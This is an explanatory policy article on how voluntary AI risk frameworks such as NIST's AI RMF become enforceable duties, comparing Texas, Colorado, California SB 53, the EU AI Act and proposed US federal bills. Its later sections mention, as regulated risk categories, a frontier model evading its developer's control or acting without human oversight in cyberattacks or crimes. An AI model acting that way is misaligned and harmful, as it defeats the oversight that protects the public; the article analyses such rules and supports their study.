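# Turning AI risk frameworks into enforceable disclosure and oversight duties

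## What AI risk frameworks contain and what makes a duty enforceable

An AI risk framework is a document that helps an organisation find, measure and reduce the harm its AI systems might do. Most are voluntary, so a company that ignores one breaks no law. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have all written them, and since 2025 legislators in the United States and Europe have been turning parts of them into law. Such a law may require a company to publish how it handles severe risks, report accidents to a state office, or let an outside auditor look at its records. Guidance usually leaves out most of what a regulator or a court needs to enforce a duty, so changing "should" to "must" is not enough to turn it into law.

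### The NIST framework

The best-known American framework is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress requested it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Drafting took 18 months, and more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST meant the framework to suit all these kinds of organisation, in any sector and for any use of AI, which largely explains why it is so general.

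The working part of the document has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern applies to the whole organisation and covers its policies, who is responsible for what, staff training and an inventory of the AI systems in use. Most users map next, writing down what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. The organisation should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead with the system. Under measure, it tests the system for safety, security, bias, privacy and other properties, both before release and regularly afterwards. Under manage, it spends money and staff time on the risks it has found and plans how to respond to incidents.

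NIST divides the four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a desirable outcome in a sentence or two, and an organisation may adopt all of them or only a few. NIST adds that the actions "do not constitute a checklist".

NIST also groups possible harms by who or what suffers them. ModelOp's *NIST AI RMF*, a software vendor's guide, lists three groups. Harm to people includes harm to civil liberties, physical and psychological safety, and economic opportunity. Harm to organisations covers business disruption, security breaches, financial loss and reputational damage. Harm to ecosystems is broader than its name suggests and includes harm to the global financial system and supply chains, as well as to natural resources and the planet.

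NIST wrote that using the framework will not, on its own, give organisations the right incentives, and it left for later evaluation the question of whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. (A profile adapts the framework to one technology or setting.) A public working group had identified the risks for NIST's first draft, and the final version has twelve that generative AI either creates or makes worse, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Next come confabulation, meaning false output that a user may believe, and dangerous, violent or hateful content. The other nine changed little from the April 2024 draft, which the auditing firm BABL AI summarised in BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking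 Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI*:

- data privacy
- environmental impact
- bias and homogenisation (outputs growing alike)
- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying too heavily on a system
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content
- the value chain, meaning trouble that arrives with other companies' data and components

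A weapons recipe and a copyright dispute sit side by side on this list, and the list itself does not rank them.

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the main framework. According to the notice above its *Executive Summary* (2023), one reason is that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This affects the framework's substance as well as its wording, since one of the six categories under the govern function is about workforce diversity and inclusion. It also shows that the executive branch can have guidance rewritten without a vote in any legislature.

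NIST has kept developing profiles to accompany the framework. It released a preliminary draft profile on AI and cybersecurity in December 2025, as the National Law Review reported, and in April 2026 Sheh and Stanley (2026) outlined another for critical infrastructure in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the term the agency now uses for AI in general, but the framework listed there keeps its old title.

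### Certificates, profiles and company documents

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, lists it among standards and certifications, alongside ISO/IEC 23894, a companion standard on AI risk. Unlike with NIST's framework, a company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001. A company that fails can lose its certificate, and perhaps the customers who wanted to see it, which is a penalty of sorts. But the standard does not oblige anyone to seek certification.

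Making guidance more detailed does not make it binding. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) rewrote NIST's subcategories for developers of the largest models. They are much firmer than NIST and list high-priority steps as the minimum they expect of any user, including setting thresholds for unacceptable risk and using adversarial testing to search for dangerous capabilities. However, a developer can skip all of these steps without breaking any rule.

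The companies that build the most capable models write their own documents, usually called safety frameworks, describing how they assess and reduce severe risks. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first in 2023. These frameworks are more specific than anything from NIST because each company knows its own models and staff. A company can also change its framework at any time, unless a law restricts changes.

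### The seven parts of an enforceable duty

A legal duty lets an outsider establish that a particular company has failed to do a particular thing, and then act on that failure. To do this, the duty needs seven parts.

1. Who must act. "Industry" cannot pay a fine, so the law has to pick out a class of companies or people by some feature they can recognise in themselves.
2. The trigger, which is the fact that brings the duty into force, such as the release of a model or an accident.
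3. The required act, described closely enough that two inspectors would agree on whether it happened.
4. The recipient. Telling a regulator, telling customers and telling the whole world are different duties, with different secrets at stake.
5. The deadline. Without one, a company that has not reported can always answer that it is about to.
6. The means of checking: records, inspections, audits, employees who may safely speak up. Silence from a company looks the same whether it had nothing to report or hid something.
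7. The sanction, meaning what the company stands to lose and who can impose the loss.

The seven need not appear in the same sentence, or even the same article. Schuett (2023), in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, found an example in the draft of the EU's AI Act. Article 9 of the draft stated that "a risk management system shall be established", but only Article 16 specified that providers of high-risk systems must establish it. Schuett also had to supply his own meanings for "established", "implemented", "documented" and "maintained", because the draft defined none of them. By his reading, a company has documented its system only if it can show the written policies to an authority on request, which gives the authority a way to check.

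Schuett separates where a rule applies from whom it binds. In the list above, territory is part of who must act, because a legislature has to decide whether the duty covers a foreign company that sells into its market.

### One NIST sentence, rewritten

Subcategory 4.3 of the manage function begins: "Incidents and errors are communicated to relevant AI actors, including affected communities." The second sentence adds that organisations follow and document their processes for tracking incidents and recovering from them.

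The provision on communicating "incidents and errors" fails on most counts as a duty. It does not specify who must communicate them, and the term could cover anything from a misspelt name to a fatal crash. The recipients are defined even more broadly, since NIST's appendix on AI actors includes designers, auditors, trade associations, advocacy groups and the general public. There is no deadline or sanction, and although the organisation documents what it does, no outsider has a right to see the documents.

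A version that a regulator could enforce might read as follows. The figures are illustrative.

> A company that offers an AI system to the public must send the state attorney general a written report within 72 hours after it learns, or with reasonable effort would have learned, that the system has caused a death or serious injury. The report must describe the event and the company's response. The company must keep its records of the event for five years and hand them over when the attorney general asks. A court may order the company to pay up to $1 million for each report that is late, missing or knowingly false.

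| Part of the duty | NIST's subcategory | The rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | No one in particular | A company that offers an AI system to the public |
| Trigger | Incidents and errors of any size | A death or serious injury that the system caused |
| Required act | Communicate | Send a written report of the event and the response |
| Recipient | Relevant AI actors, including affected communities | The state attorney general |
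| Deadline | None | 72 hours |
| Means of checking | Internal documents | Five years of records, available on request |
| Sanction | None | Up to $1 million per report, by court order |

Without the phrase about reasonable effort, the clock would start only when a company knew of an injury, and the easiest way to comply would be to avoid finding out. Schuett similarly interprets "known" risks in the draft AI Act to include those an organisation could know about with reasonable effort, since a provider could otherwise avoid its obligations by not looking for them.

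The rewritten duty omits "errors," so a lending model that misjudges thousands of applicants would not trigger a report. It also omits affected communities, so a legislature that wanted the company to notify injured people would have to write a second duty with its own recipient and deadline. The word "caused" will lead to disputes, because three days after a death a company may not know whether its system was to blame. "May have caused" would cover more of the real cases, but it would also send the attorney general a flood of reports about incidents the system did not cause.

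Choosing who must act is probably the hardest of these decisions, because one company may train a model, a second may build a product on it and a third may deploy that product. NIST has not settled the matter for its own guidance. In May 2026 it brought together more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's November bulletin on the resulting report ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work, nearly four years after the agency published the sentence above.

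### Why a harm category is not a rule

If a framework lists harm to people as a risk category, a company whose AI system harms people has not necessarily broken a rule.

Harm usually doesn't show that a company breached a duty. A company can do everything its regulator asks and still have an accident, and NIST warns that organisations cannot eliminate every incident. Companies can also skip required tests for years without causing harm. Some of the harms in the framework's categories are lawful, too. Every hiring tool that rejects an applicant deprives that person of an economic opportunity. A company that damages its own reputation has harmed an organisation, but an attorney general is unlikely to have grounds to act.

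A regulator therefore needs a threshold for acceptable risk, which NIST deliberately did not set. Its framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will bear where no existing rule or guideline settles the question. One subcategory under the framework's Measure function expects an organisation to show that the risk remaining in a system "does not exceed the risk tolerance", but the organisation both sets that tolerance and judges whether it has met it. Two companies with identical systems could disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, and both would be following the framework.

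NIST comes closest to a prohibition in its passage on unacceptable risk. If a system is already doing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, NIST advises the organisation to safely stop developing and using it until the danger is "sufficiently managed". A legislator could start from that advice, but the developer still judges which risks are catastrophic and what counts as sufficient. There is little agreed science for overruling those judgments, since NIST reports no consensus on how to measure AI risk reliably.

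NIST had decent reasons for not setting fixed numbers. A number that suited a bank might be absurd for a hospital, and NIST warns that organisations can game a metric or come to rely on it in ways its designers never expected. Those warnings apply to laws as well. But a vague statute also leaves duties unclear, as the draft AI Act did when it required providers to identify "known and foreseeable" risks. Schuett observes that providers need to know when they may stop looking for risks, yet none should escape responsibility for a disaster by calling it unforeseeable. He suggests that the effort required should grow with the size of the possible harm. That seems right as a principle, but it doesn't tell an inspector how much effort is enough. He also suggests that a risk should count as known if it has a relevant entry in a public incident database, which is more usable because an inspector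 can look it up.

### From guidance to law since 2025

Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI that helps make decisions about individuals, such as whom to hire. The laws on the most capable models came into force later. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. California's SB 53, the first US state law on frontier developers, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties don't apply until 2028.

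## Choosing the legal route from guidance to law

A legislature that wants companies to follow guidance on AI risk has six main ways of using the law. From weakest to strongest, it can:

1. protect companies that follow a named framework from liability (a safe harbour)
2. require companies to run a risk programme
3. require them to publish a framework of their own and keep to it
4. let them sign a code of practice that a regulator accepts as a way to show compliance
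5. presume that a company complies if it meets a recognised technical standard
6. forbid the release of a model until a regulator approves it

The order is rough, since a licence the regulator never refuses has less effect than a publication duty with real fines. Legislatures also combine the routes, as Colorado did with the first two in 2024, though it repealed the law before it took effect.

### Why regulators let companies write rules

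Most of these routes leave companies to write at least some of their own rules. Regulators in other industries took this approach long before AI, and two works of regulatory theory help explain when it makes sense.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described enforced self-regulation. Each company writes its own rules, and a public agency approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff then do most of the inspecting, but breaking the approved rules is illegal. Such rules can fit each business and change faster than a statute. Braithwaite, who had proposed the method a decade earlier, recognized that companies might write rules that let them evade the spirit of the law, that agencies would have to read a great many rulebooks, and that compliance staff would never be fully independent of their employer.

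Cary Coglianese and David Lazer asked in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) when a government should require planning instead of a particular technology or result. For example, it could tell a factory which filter to install, cap the factory's emissions, or require a plan for reducing them. They argued that prescribing the technology suits an industry whose companies are alike, and prescribing the result suits one where the regulator can easily measure results. Where neither condition holds, requiring a plan may be the best option left. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that toxic releases fell further at factories in US states that required pollution planning, though the difference faded after about six years.

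AI risk is hard to measure, as NIST admits, so a legal cap on it is mostly impractical. Some laws cover companies that have little in common, such as the employers, banks and hospitals that Colorado set out to regulate. Frontier developers are few and do similar work, so a government could more plausibly prescribe the same precautions to all of them. The better argument for letting them write their own precautions is that the technology changes quickly and they know it better than officials do.

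### Safe harbours and the Texas example

A safe harbour only works alongside some other rule. The legislature first makes companies liable for something, then exempts those that followed a named framework. This costs the state little and gives companies a reason to adopt guidance they could otherwise ignore, but that reason is weak if the liability they avoid is small.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027. Among other things, the act forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm or crime. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review escapes liability if it "substantially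 complies" with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

That is a fairly weak reason to adopt the profile. The act also protects companies that discover a violation through testing or a complaint, whether or not they follow any framework. Most of the act's prohibitions depend on intent, so a company that is merely careless faces little risk of liability under them.

A company might also struggle to show that it complied, because NIST's guidance sets no minimum. The Texas act refers to the profile's most recent version, so NIST could change what the safe harbour requires without a vote in Texas.

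Some critics of safe harbours worry more that they would remove too much liability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for federal law, treats liability for severe harms as what would give a developer's other obligations consequences. A blanket safe harbour would remove that liability.

### Colorado's duty to run a risk programme

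Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, went much further than Texas's law. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers and deployers (companies that used these systems on people) had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which included unintended but unlawful differences in outcome.

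Most deployers had to run a risk-management programme, and the act named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards for judging whether that programme was reasonable. They also had to assess each system's impact at least once a year, notify the people affected, and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general within 90 days.

In return, if a company met the act's requirements, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. A company that found and fixed a violation also had a defence if it was otherwise following NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

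The act therefore gave voluntary guidance legal weight, but it didn't set the limit on acceptable risk that NIST had left out. The attorney general would have had to argue, one company at a time, about how much risk was reasonable.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with open reservations. He objected to its "complex compliance regime" and to its coverage of discrimination regardless of intent, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. Industry strongly opposed the act, and the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026 while it looked for a compromise.

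In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block Colorado's act. It argued mainly that the state was violating the First Amendment by interfering with what AI models produce and dictating what developers must disclose. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that the act denied people equal protection because it pressed companies to correct unintended differences between groups, yet exempted programmes meant to increase diversity.

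The court never decided whether xAI's challenge to the 2024 act was valid. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the attorney general and xAI jointly asked for the pause that the court ordered on 27 April, although *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls it a temporary restraining order, which might suggest that the court had sided with xAI. The order bars the state from enforcing the act, or any replacement passed in the same session, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI had until 11 June to request one against the new law.

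### What Colorado kept

On 14 May 2026 Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which had passed both houses by large majorities. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the court blocks it. The new law eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and relies mainly on telling people what happened to them.

| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 law (SB 26-189) |
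|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Notices, documentation and human review |
| Risk programme | Required, with NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 as yardsticks | None |
| Impact assessments | At least once a year | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of finding discrimination | None |
| Protection for companies | Presumption of reasonable care, and a defence for those that fixed violations and followed a framework | 60 days to fix a violation where possible |
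| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The law applies when a system's output affects a decision and is more than a trivial factor in it. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the system.

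Developers must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Both must keep records for three years. The 60-day cure period does not protect a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and it expires in 2030.

Critics of the 2024 act reasonably objected to its cost, since a small lender that bought a scoring tool might have had to run an entire management system for it. The new duties are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a company sent a notice within 30 days far more easily than whether it took reasonable care.

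Supporters of the original approach make a good point that notices come too late and reach the wrong people. A rejected applicant sees only one rejection, so only the company can see whether its tool rejects older applicants twice as often, and the new law does not require it to check. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, and SB 26-189 divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, but someone has to discover the discrimination before they can sue.

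Colorado's retreat is weak evidence about whether a risk-programme duty is constitutional, because no court decided the question. It does suggest that such a duty is politically difficult to impose on thousands of ordinary businesses at once.

### A duty to publish and follow one's own framework

Laws on frontier developers fall on far fewer companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus around this approach, a marked change from when OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models.

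Having a regulator hold a company to its own promises is attractive because those promises are more specific than anything a legislature is likely to write. But unlike in the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite described, no agency has to approve the rules first. A cautious company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than a careless one that promises little.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies argued that government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards, and that transparency would keep falling short without them. That seems right where a published framework is weak. It is less obvious that government could write a better one today, because there is little agreement on how to measure the risks.

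### The EU's code of practice

In the EU, a public body oversees the promises companies make. The AI Act sets broad duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from more than 1,000 participants. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

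Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the legal duties it covers whether or not they sign. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it meets those duties. The European Commission has told signatories that it will focus on whether they follow the code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing gives a company neither immunity nor a legal presumption of compliance.

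A company that refuses to sign the code must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information. In practice, non-signatories are therefore also measured against the code. Meta refused to sign in 2025, objecting that the code went beyond the act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Most other leading Western developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the whole code.

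The safety and security chapter comes close to enforced self-regulation. Each signatory writes its own framework, including its own criteria for acceptable risk, and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office doesn't formally approve the framework, but it can challenge a poor one under the act. The Commission could have imposed common rules if the drafters had failed to produce an adequate code, which gave companies a reason to help write it. Helping to write the code also gives them a chance to weaken it, since it isn't much use to the Commission if nobody signs it.

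### Standards that give a presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard gives a company more legal protection than the code does. European standards bodies write the standard at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Authorities must then presume that a company meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they prove otherwise.

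The EU has used this method since the 1980s for products such as toys and lifts. The legislature sets the goal, and engineers work out the tests. Following the standard is usually the cheapest way to comply, so most manufacturers do, even though the law allows other ways.

AI has shown how slow the method can be. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the standards weren't ready. Committees in which industry does much of the work can therefore delay a law for a long time if it depends on their standards.

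Access to the standards can also be a problem, because standards bodies sell them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in disclosing the ones at issue overrode the publishers' commercial interests.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because the standard is not harmonised under the act. A certified company still has to show that it meets the act's requirements.

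### What would make the White House Accord enforceable

The US federal government has so far relied on signed promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to four layers of oversight for frontier models: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board supervision. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord was called "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

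*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December the White House's AI task force gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The Accord therefore now specifies which companies must act, what they must do and by when, which is more than NIST's framework offers. However, Reuters reported that the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after companies must hire their auditors. The Accord sets no penalty for companies that miss either date.

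Existing law could already penalize some false claims about AI safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a company that announced an independent audit and never had one might be liable. Either would have to show that the claim was misleading and that it mattered to consumers, which is feasible for "we hired an auditor" but much harder for "we maintain strong controls". Investors in a listed company could bring a similar case if false statements about its safety controls cost them money.

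Contracts would be firmer. A federal agency could write the promises into its agreements to buy AI services, and a company that broke them could lose the contract. If the company knowingly and falsely certified compliance to get paid, it could also face damages under the False Claims Act. But a contract binds only companies that want the government's business, and officials may be reluctant to enforce it if that means losing a useful supplier.

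A statute would reach companies that never signed the Accord. Senator Schiff (2026) makes this argument about independent monitors in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and wants legislation to require them inside all AI companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House has been considering whether to give the Accord legal force. The White House would still have to decide what the auditors check and who sees their findings.

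### Approval before release

Approval is the only one of the six routes that stops a model before the public can use it. The United States already has something like approval without a licensing statute. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 as a limited preview for trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

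Informal approval can be quick, but outsiders can't tell what test the model passed or whether a rival would face the same one. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates objected to a confidential review process and asked the president to publish the voluntary framework behind it. If the government turned a company down under such a process, the company would also have little to appeal against.

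Three proposals in Congress would give federal control of AI a legal basis. Hashim and colleagues find that all three share the same basic structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
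|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

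The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bill by Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. That version would have imposed tiered duties based on a developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office. It would also have overridden some state laws. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards and so falls short of what the advocates asked of the Senate.

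The MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. The difference between a licence and a power to block releases matters most when the regulator is slow. Under a licence, an understaffed regulator delays every model, including safe ones, whereas if the government has to step in to stop a release, the same staff shortage lets dangerous models through.

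The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest in regulating companies' internal work. Its evaluators would test models before developers used them internally, as well as before release. Rules that cover only release miss the damage a model can do while only its developer is using it. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

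*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties for violations and emergency powers over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

All of this would need a capable regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement for evaluation before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to enforce it, so the centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch. That favours the SAFE AI approach for now, and gives some reason to think approval could work for frontier models, even though it would be unworkable for every hiring tool in Colorado.

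The draft's timetable is harder to defend. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, but the emergency powers would start almost immediately. For more than a year, the Commerce Secretary could order a company to halt a model even though the government's standards for judging it had not yet taken effect.

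## Turning risk categories into thresholds and tests

A law on severe AI risk has to specify which companies it covers and how much harm counts. California set both mainly with numbers, and New York and Illinois copied its numbers. The EU uses a number to identify the most capable models but leaves how much harm counts to judgement.

### Which companies the law covers

Under California's SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report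 with each new model and report serious incidents.

Engineers usually estimate training compute as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or fragment of training text). Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over California's threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, but it is less rigid. A provider can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

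Legislators like training compute as a threshold because a company can calculate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. But it is a poor measure of danger, partly because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2025 would need an eighth as many in 2029, which is close to the EU's threshold. LawAI, a legal research institute, also points to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, and to models that improve their answers by computing for longer after training, neither of which adds much to the training total. The Carnegie Endowment observed that in 2025 California's threshold missed DeepSeek's latest models, although US government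 tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones.

The same threshold may also come to cover too many companies, because falling costs could let those far from the frontier reach it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that the cost of a 10^26 training run could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029.

Companies can also disagree about which computing to count. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention the computing a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, which the Commission's guidelines do count.

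Revenue is easier to check because accountants already audit it, but it measures a company's ability to pay for compliance better than it measures danger. California's legislators first set the revenue test at $100 million to spare start-ups. They later raised it to $500 million, a change that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists among several concessions to opponents. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models and avoid the stricter duties. A company whose sales rose sharply in February could also avoid them, at least until the following January.

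A user threshold measures reach. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model with at least 10,000 registered business users is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market, which is one of the criteria the Commission can weigh when designating a model. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies its strictest duties only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

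User counts make sense as thresholds for harms that grow with an audience. They are nearly useless for a weapons recipe, which can cause harm with only one reader, or for a model that only its developer uses. Nobody can reliably count the users of a model that anyone can download, and even a website's total can be disputed in court. The retailer Zalando put its relevant users at about 30 million, but in 2025 the EU's General Court accepted the Commission's figure of more than 83 million.

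None of these measures is likely to work for long, so it matters who can change them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) called thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and advised policymakers to plan for replacing the metric as well as the number. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology only sends recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027. In the EU, the Commission can itself amend the compute threshold.

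Another option is to regulate large AI companies as businesses, whatever models they train. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested this in an earlier paper, comparing it with how the United States regulates insurance and financial services.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

The definition in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) contains several tests, and a risk has to meet all of them.

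California's act requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but defines neither word and gives no probability. A court would probably ask what a reasonable developer would anticipate and whether the risk was more than trivial, but it is unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass death would qualify. Britain's Health and Safety Executive was more precise in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. California's act uses almost the same number of people but doesn't set a frequency.

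The risk must also come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so it can arise before release, for instance if someone could steal the model from the developer's servers. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be its only cause.

The harm must also include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. It is less clear whether lost sales count, and these can make up most of the cost of a cyberattack. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, put the cost of the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at £1.9 billion, most of it from lost production.

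All the harm has to arise from a "single incident". If a chatbot contributed to 200 deaths in 200 separate conversations, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under the act. Influence on public opinion also falls outside the definition because its effects are spread across many conversations and rarely include injury or property damage.

Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

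- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The wording on cyberattacks leaves a large gap. If criminals directed a model through every step of an attack that destroyed $5 billion of property, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition because humans were overseeing it. Human oversight would not exclude a case in which they used the same model to build a nerve agent.

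The act also excludes lawful federal activity, harm from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute, and information available in "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The last exclusion fits Bommasani and colleagues' advice to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. But a model can turn scattered public papers into a usable plan, and it isn't clear whether that plan would count as substantially similar to the papers.

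### Systemic risk in EU law

The AI Act defines systemic risk qualitatively, with no threshold for deaths or monetary damage. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model.

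Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. To identify other risks, they consider characteristics such as how fast the harm would happen, whether it would cascade and how hard it would be to reverse, all of which Chin (2025) lists in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*.

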